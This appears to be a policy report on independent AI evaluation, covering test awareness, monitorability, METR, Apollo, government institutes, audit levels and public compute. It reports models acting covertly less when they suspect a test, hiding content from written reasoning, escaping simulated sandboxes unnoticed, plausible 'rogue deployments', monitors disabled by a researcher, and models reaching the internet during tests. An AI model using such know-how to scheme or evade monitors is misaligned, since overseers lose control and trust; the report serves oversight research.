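To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages into other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required permission to rewrite the model's reasoning midway, which no customer has.

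A model can also recognise a test without saying so in its text. Anthropic used probes on its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unstated recognition 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for stated recognition. Another method, which translates a model's internal activity into words, found signs of unstated recognition 16% of the time. Someone reading only the text would have missed most of these cases.

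Apollo Research goes further than these rates support when it concludes that evaluators must assume test recognition is always present and always materially affects black-box results. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of real tasks and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 6.5% of tests, the tester will observe covert actions in 9.35% of runs, close to the true rate, compared with only 2% if it recognises 80% of tests.

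Those published rates are averages, and models are likely to recognize that they are being tested most often where recognition does the most harm. A test that tempts an agent with an exposed password looks less like ordinary work than a request to fix a spreadsheet does. Apollo's case for deeper access is sound on this point, because a university testing a closed model can't run the probes and so can't tell whether its result is off by a twentieth or by a factor of five.

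If a university finds a serious fault through black-box testing, the finding keeps its full weight, because on this evidence a model that suspects a test is less likely to misbehave. A clean result is weaker evidence, since the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. Clean results are also what developers most want outsiders to produce.

Some test questions are hard to tell apart from real ones. A question about chest pain reads the same whether a patient or a researcher types it, and researchers can use questions that real patients have asked. Universities are well placed to collect realistic material like this because many have hospitals, law clinics and schools of education.

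### Reasoning that models do not write down

AISI has also tracked whether AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after accidents might each become harder. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises their results.

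One measure is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. An evaluator who obtains a model's full reasoning text can therefore no longer assume that it includes every difficult step.

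The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the test doesn't estimate how often they would do this unprompted.

In a third test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can access, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try; across all runs, it escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time. The test used an unreleased version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the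 escapes that required the most complicated steps.

These results weaken tests of why a model did something, because reasoning text was the easiest evidence to use for them. Tests where the tester marks only the answer, such as a set of physics problems, work as well as before. Universities have been asking developers for reasoning text, but it will be less useful by the time they get it, so they now have a greater need for white-box access.

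### How old the tested models are

Much academic testing does not make full use of the limited access that universities have. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of these papers, they compared the best model each paper tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale and sets GPT-5 at 150.

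The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. A gap of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its Claude Opus 4.5. In the first quarter of 2026, the best model in a paper was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released nearly two years earlier.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Fewer than a fifth of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave a test date, so for the rest they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the scale. But researchers who record their dates may also be more careful to choose a current model, so the true gap is probably between the two figures. It was positive under every assumption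 Gringras and Salahshoor tried.

Testing an old model would matter less if papers were clear about what they had tested, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A doctor who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may not learn that the researchers tested a cheap model from two years ago. Papers with negative conclusions tested models no further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones did, so critics of AI don't seem to be choosing weak models to make their point.

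Medicine shows the pattern in more detail. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 medical papers and calculated the age of the newest model at publication for about half of them. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median was 21 months in randomised trials, the strongest form of medical evidence, and three months in preprints, which researchers post online before peer review.

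Randomised trials tested older models than other papers did because 62% of the trials tested a discontinued model family. Among studies of families that developers were still updating, the trials tested models about as recent as those in other papers, which suggests that the length of trials does not explain the difference. That comparison included only 22 trials, however, so slow trials may still add some delay. Only half of the randomised trials identified the version they tested, so nobody can repeat the others exactly.

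*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) reached a compatible result from 1,845 publications. Some journal articles appeared after a newer model had replaced the one they tested. Of those whose history Gabashvili could trace, 80.6% were already out of date when the journal received them. Faster peer review would therefore fix only part of the problem. Posting preprints helps more, as does planning a trial so that researchers can swap in a newer model partway through.

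None of these studies establishes why researchers test old models. Price may be one reason, and hospital approval for a particular product may be another. Lack of special access can't be the main reason, because a newer model was on public sale in most of these cases. Kapoor and colleagues published their tests of GPT-5 about two months after its release, which shows that a university team can test new models soon after release when it has built the software to do so.

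Old results still have some use, because organisations don't replace their software every time a developer releases a model. A hospital that has run the same system since 2025 should want a careful study of it. The study needs to state exactly which version and settings the researchers tested, and too few papers do.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Universities can avoid most limits on access by studying open-weight models. These models are behind the best closed ones, but the delay is now fairly short, at least in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI measured a delay of four to seven months for two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down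 from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Both estimates cover only hacking skills, and the delay in medicine or persuasion could be quite different. Still, a six-month delay is much shorter than the average medical paper's 18 months. A researcher who switched from GPT-4o to the best current open-weight model would often be studying a model closer to the frontier, with full access to its weights.

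Open models work best as stand-ins for closed ones when the question is how models of a certain type behave. A team can test whether a little extra training removes safeguards, whether probes can detect that a model has recognised a test, or whether a new monitoring method works. If a method fails on an open model that the team can fully inspect, nobody should trust it on a closed one. A university may be better placed to do this work than a company's contractor, since it needs no permission and can publish everything, including the model's internal activity.

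Some faults also carry over directly from open models to closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to develop them on open models, then trying the same text on the closed ones. A university can use this method to find weaknesses in a closed system that it would probably never find through a customer's account alone. An attack that fails to carry over doesn't show that the closed model is safe, because a different attack might succeed.

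Open-weight models also need testing in their own right, because anybody can remove their safeguards and no developer can withdraw a model once people have copied it. Researchers who want to know what a criminal with modest resources could do with AI next year should study the best open-weight model. The leading closed models roughly indicate what its successor will be able to do.

Tests on an open-weight stand-in can't show how a particular company's product behaves. If Anthropic states that a new model resists planting hidden errors in code, tests on a Chinese model with different training data can't show whether that is true. They also can't test the filters, monitors and instructions that surround a closed model, which may matter as much to its safety as the weights do. Companies that release a model's weights don't necessarily disclose much else about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba,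 three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30 out of 100 in the Transparency Index, below the average for all companies.

The delay matters most when an ability arrives suddenly. Earlier models that AISI tested could solve six-minute problems without written working, but GPT-6 Astra solved 40-minute problems. A university studying an open model six months behind might have concluded, correctly for that model, that reading its written reasoning was a reasonable way to supervise it, but this conclusion would already have been doubtful for the system that OpenAI's customers were using.

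## Non-profit, government and commercial evaluators

A few organisations outside the universities test models that the public can't yet use. The best known are METR, Apollo Research, and the British and American government institutes. They could do much of the independent evaluation that universities don't, provided they have enough people and developers can't control what the evaluators report.

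### METR

METR studies whether AI companies are on course to lose control of their agents. It lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, as well as its leaders and policy team. Nearly all its money comes from donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it a great deal of free use of their models.

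Impala's undated summary of METR's accounts, *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, shows revenue of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million. The year's surplus equals METR's net assets, so the accounts probably cover its first year as a separate charity, and its budget has probably grown since. That spending would pay for about 14 researchers' use of agents for a year at OpenAI's median rate.

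METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes its largest recent project, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used the models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not hide a large one from a company that was actively investigating, but expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

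A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought a model of the time would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors didn't cover the researcher's notes, which would have revealed the attempt almost immediately.

These findings were probably unwelcome to Anthropic, yet five months after METR published them, the company gave METR employee-like access. METR therefore comes close to refuting the premise that no other independent body makes up for the universities' loss. Its independence is still limited, since any of the four companies could withdraw its access. But universities had never tested four companies' internal models, so these models now receive more outside scrutiny than before.

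METR described the project to its donors as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. Parts of it still relied on the companies' word. For example, METR thought monitoring models' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible.

Each company also received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR released, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement. A company could therefore keep non-public evidence for a conclusion out of the public version, even if it couldn't change the conclusion.

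METR also restricts information internally. Under the rules in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer they are working with, and they refer to it by code name. These rules make companies more willing to share, but they also mean that fewer colleagues can check the work before it is published.

### Apollo Research

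Apollo Research specialises in evaluating models for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. In December 2024 it was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and it reported that fundraising took up much of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024).

In January 2026 Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a non-profit could supply. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y funded a product team, while philanthropy continues to support its policy work and some of its research. Apollo has reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put its mission first. One of these seats will exist only when the board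 expands.

Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and any payment that depends on the result. It starts every project at its highest level of secrecy, and staff must justify any move towards openness.

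Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 entries for developers' system cards between August 2024 and July 2026. Twelve concern OpenAI models, three Anthropic's and one Meta's. The list doesn't include fees, and some jobs were surely bigger than others. But if Apollo's income from testing follows anything like the same pattern, OpenAI supplies far more of it than the 10 or 15% at which other professions start to worry about an auditor's independence.

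Apollo's findings are sometimes unfavorable to developers. In May 2025 it reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had previously studied. Anthropic still had Apollo test Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months later. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator willing to withhold an assessment can resist some pressure, although Apollo's refusal didn't stop the model's release.

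According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations had become Apollo's second priority, behind research into how scheming arises, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo was also developing Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents. If a frontier developer bought Watcher, Apollo would be evaluating one of its own customers.

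### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, an annual budget of £66 million and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. That budget is roughly 11 times the spending in METR's accounts. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

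Brundage and colleagues argue that governments should set the rules and leave most auditing to private bodies, because governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise and shouldn't hold all the power over AI oversight. The British institute is good evidence against the first reason, since it has at least four times as many technical staff as METR. The second reason is harder to answer, because the institute is part of a government department and ministers can change its priorities or hold back a report.

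The AI Security Institute has said that its researchers settle their methods and get the form of their report approved before they receive a model. This makes quiet interference harder, because anyone who later wanted to drop an awkward test would have to depart from a written plan. Outsiders would notice the change only if they could see the plan.

The government also has its own interests in the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new national biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). None of this goes to the institute, but the institute tests both developers' models, and a minister who wants the laboratory to succeed has a reason not to quarrel with the companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate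 path" while calls for regulation grow.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, also tests models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit the US and British institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. University researchers with only a customer's account couldn't have done this work. But the American institute is as exposed to politics as the British one. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it and changed its mission.

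### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues count third-party work as an audit only if it is rigorous and based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Most of the work that non-profit, government and commercial evaluators do does not meet this standard.

They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead. A developer might tightly control its public chatbot while its engineers use a more capable internal model with broader permissions. An auditor who saw only the chatbot would correctly report that it was well controlled, but readers might wrongly assume that the company controlled all its models equally well.

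Their paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how confident an auditor can be in a finding. An audit at a high level could therefore show with little doubt that a company's safeguards are good or that they are poor.

| Level | Length | Access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
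| 2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

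Suppose a company secretly trains a dangerous model. A level 1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements and would probably never hear of the model. A level 2 auditor gathers direct evidence, for instance by rerunning some of the company's tests, but samples only part of its activity and assumes that nobody is lying. A level 3 auditor compares the company's total use of computing power with the training runs it has declared, so a large undeclared run would appear as a discrepancy. Level 4 also accounts for the possibility that the company falsifies those records. Brundage and colleagues took level 4 from arms control and suggest it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

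A January 2026 paper places the best existing practice at level 1 on a scale for audits. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach that level. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, which falls below level 1. The paper recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It describes level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible for now, but says that with enough investment level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027.

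METR's study of the four companies falls somewhere between levels 1 and 2. It went beyond level 1 by covering internal models and several companies' monitoring practices. But METR still had to accept some important statements it couldn't verify, and level 2 is meant to reduce that reliance. Apollo Research describes its current pilot at OpenAI as six evaluators working for four months across training, testing and internal use. That is long enough for level 2, but whether the pilot reaches that level will depend on what the evaluators can see.

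Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain, but the developers could afford the audits even if the estimates are several times too low. A level 1 audit would cost about as much as six months to a year of agent use by the median OpenAI researcher, a sum that would be a large grant for most university groups.

### Six companies in need of auditors

In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The White House published deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date each must form an internal safety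 team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The companies are thus due to have auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors would check. Auditors can work from other criteria in the meantime, but a company that hires its auditor first may be tempted to write standards it already meets. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An audit still under way in 2028 would not break the commitment.

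Filling six contracts quickly will be hard. If every company wanted a team the size of Apollo's pilot year-round, they would need 36 evaluators in total, more than METR's entire listed technical staff. Less specialised firms could take some of the work, such as checking whether managers followed a release procedure, but testing whether a model is hiding an ability requires people who have done it before.

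Running these tests safely also takes skill. OpenAI has described incidents at two outside testing partners in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations that were meant to confine them. The partners' test configurations and controls hadn't kept up with the models. A firm that starts testing frontier models in January to meet new demand could cause an accident too. Developers have made similar mistakes, so these incidents don't justify leaving the testing to them.

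No auditor can yet certify that a frontier system is safe. The AI Security Institute judged in its early account of testing that the science was too young for that. Financial auditors have long faced what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", because the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less. The public is likely to misunderstand AI audits in the same way if a company can announce that it has passed one without saying at what level.

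### Who pays the auditor, and who licenses it

Companies normally pay for their own financial audits. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after major accounting frauds, as warnings against auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients.

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm would have met any sensible limit on the share of income from one client. But Enron was a very important client for the office that handled it, and more than half the money was for consulting and other work besides the audit. Such a limit would therefore not be enough for AI auditors. They also need rules about what else they may sell to the companies they audit and how the staff on the job are rewarded.

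Even a specialist firm that audited all six signatories and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each, which is above the usual threshold. Financial auditors can also rely on demand because the law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, whereas an AI company can leave a voluntary accord.

Client payment has worked better in product testing. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to certify their goods. This works if customers avoid uncertified products, because the mark has value only while customers trust it. Hospitals and banks could create similar pressure by refusing to buy AI systems without a credible audit, but so far they have shown little sign that they can tell a credible audit from a weak one.

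Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at level 3 and above. One way is for developers to pay into a common fund that someone else distributes. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 with more than $10 million, is a small precedent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round of grants chosen from over 100 proposals, including one to the University of Illinois to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers. Such a fund makes an auditor's next payment depend less on what it finds. The AI Safety Fund would need to be much larger to pay for audits, and it would need to be independent of the developers' association.

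Licensing is another way to control quality. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to be licensed. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of accreditation for auditors and an oversight body that could withdraw it. Their model is the board that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal.

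The case against licensing evaluators is that few people are qualified and the methods aren't settled. A strict scheme introduced now might protect the first firms to be licensed and shut out a university group with better ideas. But without licences, a developer could satisfy the accord by hiring a friendly consultancy that has never tested a model. A reasonable compromise would be to require accreditation only for audits that companies use to meet a commitment or a legal duty. Anyone should remain free to test a product on sale and publish the results.

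### A shared pool of people

Evaluators recruit from the same places as developers. The AI Security Institute says that its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). People do leave frontier companies for public work, and they bring knowledge of how those companies operate that an academic would take years to acquire.

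METR's progress report mentions hiring researchers out of top PhD programmes. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder wrote that it also has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier companies. She called hiring excellent researchers and engineers the main limit on METR's work, and added that fundraising restricts recruitment because pay at those companies has risen so fast.

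METR's *Careers* page now advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Base salaries exclude shares, which can make up much of an AI developer's offer and which a charity can't match. METR's offer is still probably well above what most universities pay a new researcher. A university may lose a promising graduate to METR, but she will still be working in independent evaluation.

People also move from evaluators to developers, or consider it, like the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic while assessing the company. Others move between evaluators. Impala's page on METR names Rajiv Dattani, and Brundage and colleagues list him as a co-author affiliated with the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI systems. These individual cases can't establish whether evaluators gain more people from developers than they lose to them.

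By their own figures, the British institute and METR have only about 125 technical staff between them, while roughly 400 academic AI researchers a year were leaving for industry in the United States alone in the early 2020s. Most of those researchers never audited anything, so the evaluators don't need to replace them one for one. But a developer would do more damage to independent evaluation by hiring ten of METR's 25 technical staff than by hiring ten average professors.

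Apollo Research makes a good argument for putting scarce specialists in outside organisations. Detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and a team that works with several developers can share what it learns among them. Apollo sells this service, but the argument also applies to METR and the government institutes. However, a few specialists who have worked together and use the same tools may miss the same problems. Apollo Research's *Our blog* records its decision to adopt Inspect, free testing software from the British institute, which also helps to fund METR. Agreement among Apollo, METR and the British institute is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among three unconnected organisations would be.

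### Work that universities are better placed to do

Universities' most obvious contribution is training new evaluators. METR can hire from doctoral programmes only because universities run them, and an organisation with 25 technical staff and a model to assess before its release next month has little time to teach. The AI Security Institute partly recognises this by offering more than £15 million in grants, some of it for outside research teams. If universities lose the professors who supervise work on testing, evaluators will have fewer good applicants a few years later.

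Universities also study questions that the specialist bodies leave out. METR concentrates on loss of control and Apollo on scheming. Brundage and colleagues propose a broader auditing scheme that covers misuse, accidents, security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. But they deliberately leave out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Their scheme also focuses on closed models and their developers, so it doesn't cover a company that builds a product on someone else's model.

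A hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant from such a company could therefore have a good audit of the underlying model without knowing how the assistant performs on the hospital's patients. Frontier developers have little reason to pay for a study of that performance. A medical school could do the study and repeat it when the model changes.

Apollo gave evaluations lower priority for a sensible scientific reason, but anyone relying on the same tests from year to year would have reason to worry. Long projects are in principle easier to protect in a university, because a professor with a permanent post can keep a measurement going after funders lose interest. Students and postdocs move on, so the test also needs good records and a permanent member of staff to maintain it.

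Openness gives universities less of an advantage than academics sometimes suppose, because other evaluators also release their tools. The British institute gives away Inspect, and METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, which at least one government unit uses. But these bodies often can't release the private evidence behind a finding. A university that tests a public product can usually publish its questions, the model's answers and its own mistakes, so other people can check the whole study.

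University researchers can also check the evaluators' tools and results, as the Princeton-led leaderboard team and Fithian have done. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists and insurers to pay for public studies of the quality of audits. Once the six companies' auditors begin to publish, a statistician could check whether their samples were large enough to support their conclusions, and a law professor could compare the terms of their contracts. Neither would need to ask a developer for access to a model.

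## Shared public compute

Several governments now give computing time to researchers who can't buy enough of it. The government pays for a large machine or borrows time on one, and a university or national laboratory usually runs it. Researchers apply for GPU-hours, each of which is the use of one chip for an hour. Academics whose applications succeed pay nothing for the time, but the award normally doesn't include money for salaries.

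### The American, British and European programmes

The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the United States' National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. Government Executive (2026) reported in September that it was becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. NAIRR mostly shares machines that belong to others. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes the pilot as a federation of federal supercomputers, cloud credits from companies, datasets and trained models. NSF counts more than 800 research projects since the launch and more than 25 private partners.

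A new operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center and its counterpart in Texas, will run the application portal, coordinate the machines' owners and train users. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) reported a plan to spend $35 million a year for up to five years. Granted gives $35 million for the whole five years, which is probably right because it was writing after the award and cites the award number. That is $7 million a year, the 2024 price of about 35 eight-GPU machines, so the centre cannot buy many chips of its own. NSF is also starting a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs, beginning with ten, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

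Britain has bought its own supercomputers for the AI Research Resource (AIRR). They include Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, 18 times as many as Princeton announced in 2024. UKRI, the national research funder, says in its guide for applicants, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, that a new Cambridge machine, Zenith, replaced Dawn in October 2026. The government will have spent over £350 million on the Bristol and Cambridge clusters by 2030 and has promised a further £1 billion to expand AIRR's capacity twentyfold by then.

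The expansion includes a £750 million supercomputer whose first phase should open in early 2028. The British science ministry, DSIT, seeks a site for it in *Expression of Interest* (2026), which says the machine should support large-scale inference and AI agents. That suits evaluators, who mostly run models rather than train them.

The European Union has 19 "AI Factories", which combine access to supercomputers with technical help, and 13 smaller "antennas". In *AI Factories*, EuroHPC JU, the joint body that runs Europe's public supercomputers, presents them mainly as free support for small companies and start-ups. In January, EuroHPC JU (2026) listed ten factories as still waiting for new machines. Others already have powerful ones, and by November Europe's JUPITER ranked fifth in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*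 (2026). The EU has also invited bids for seven much larger "gigafactories", which are expected to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

### How researchers get time

| Route | Who it is for | Size of award | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | Researchers and companies | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months | About a month |
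| UK open access call, 2026 | Researchers and companies | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or 12 months | At least five weeks after the deadline |
| EU AI for Science | Scientists, public bodies, companies in EU projects | Varies by machine, for six months | Up to a month after a cut-off date |
| EU Fast Lane | Small companies and start-ups | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over three months | Approval in four working days |

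British academics usually apply for public compute through the Gateway. A staff member gives each application a light review and places it in one of three tiers. If applicants in the top tier request more computing time than is available, a partial lottery determines who receives it, with priority for people who have never used the service. UKRI makes awards every fortnight.

Applicants for larger awards review one another's proposals. Under the British government's *AI open access call* (2026), each applicant had to assess up to five competing proposals and had their own disqualified if they missed the review deadline. The call offered 8 million GPU-hours, about 17% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year if every chip ran constantly. Five awards of the maximum size would have used most of the 8 million.

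A European academic may wait longer for public compute than a European start-up. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) sets a cut-off about every two months and promises access within a month of each one, so an applicant who just misses a cut-off could wait three months. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises small companies an answer in four working days. Frontier agents are improving so quickly that an evaluation plan can become outdated in three months.

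### What 10,000 GPU-hours buys

Suppose a British university group wins a full Gateway award and wants to test a trillion-parameter open-weight model, whose weights take up 1,000 GB at one byte each. Each Isambard-AI chip has 96 GB of fast memory, so 16 chips can hold the model and leave about a third of their memory for the text it is processing. The award would cover 625 hours on those 16 chips, or 26 days of continuous use.

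The table assumes that the 16 chips together produce 500 tokens a second, which is a cautious figure.

| Evaluation of the open model | Machine time | GPU-hours | Share of the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question set using 10 million tokens | 16 chips for 5.6 hours | 89 | 1% |
| 300 agent attempts of four hours each, ten at a time | 16 chips for 120 hours | 1,920 | 19% |
| Training a small set of added weights to see if safeguards come off | 32 chips for a day | 768 | 8% |
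| Retraining all the weights | 200 chips for a day | 4,800 | 48% |

The group could do all four and have almost a quarter of its time left, which it will need to correct mistakes. If it used over 90% of the award before the three months ended, it could request a single top-up of 50%.

The same award would be far too small to train a frontier model. Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations if the model uses every weight for every token. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, this would require more than 8,000 Gateway awards. An allocation that is tiny compared with a company's fleet can still be enough for a serious evaluation.

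Shared public compute does not cover labor. The group would need another grant to have skilled workers attempt the agents' tasks for comparison, which could cost about $108,000. The computing time is worth roughly $19,000 at the 2024 price of reserving a machine from Amazon for five years.

GPU-hours also differ from one machine to another. Delta, a public supercomputer in Illinois, counts an hour on an older Nvidia A100 as one unit, and ACCESS's *NCSA Delta GPU* lists an hour on the newer H200 as three. An award of 10,000 units on Delta would run an eight-GPU H200 machine for 17 days. Some NAIRR awards are bigger. Nvidia has given researchers at least four of its DGX machines for at least a month, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). With eight GPUs in each, that comes to about 23,000 GPU-hours.

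### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers who get time on a supercomputer must still load a model, split it across several machines and keep it running. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University set up with a $9 million NSF award, removes most of that work. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes how it does so.

A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop using NNsight, a free software library. The experiment might read the activity in the model's sixteenth layer, or set three chosen neurons to a high value to see how the answer changes. In one example, setting neurons this way makes a model complete "The truth is the" with a word like "lie". NNsight turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. The server carries out the operations while the model runs and returns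 only the results the researcher asked to keep. Some jobs take a fraction of a second. Many people can use the same copy of the model at once, whereas on an ordinary supercomputer each person would have to load a separate copy.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the inner workings of models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a standard multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%, although much better open models were available. They suggest that engineering problems are part of the reason. Small models are also quicker to experiment on, so some researchers may have preferred them.

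As of June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed only 32 GPUs: eight H200s in one machine and four older A40s in each of six others. The H200 machine has 1,128 GB of memory, enough to hold the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters, or 810 GB at two bytes each) or DeepSeek R1 (671 GB at one byte each), but not both. NDIF kept two smaller Llama models running and the two larger models on standby. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would fit, but would leave little room for users' experiments.

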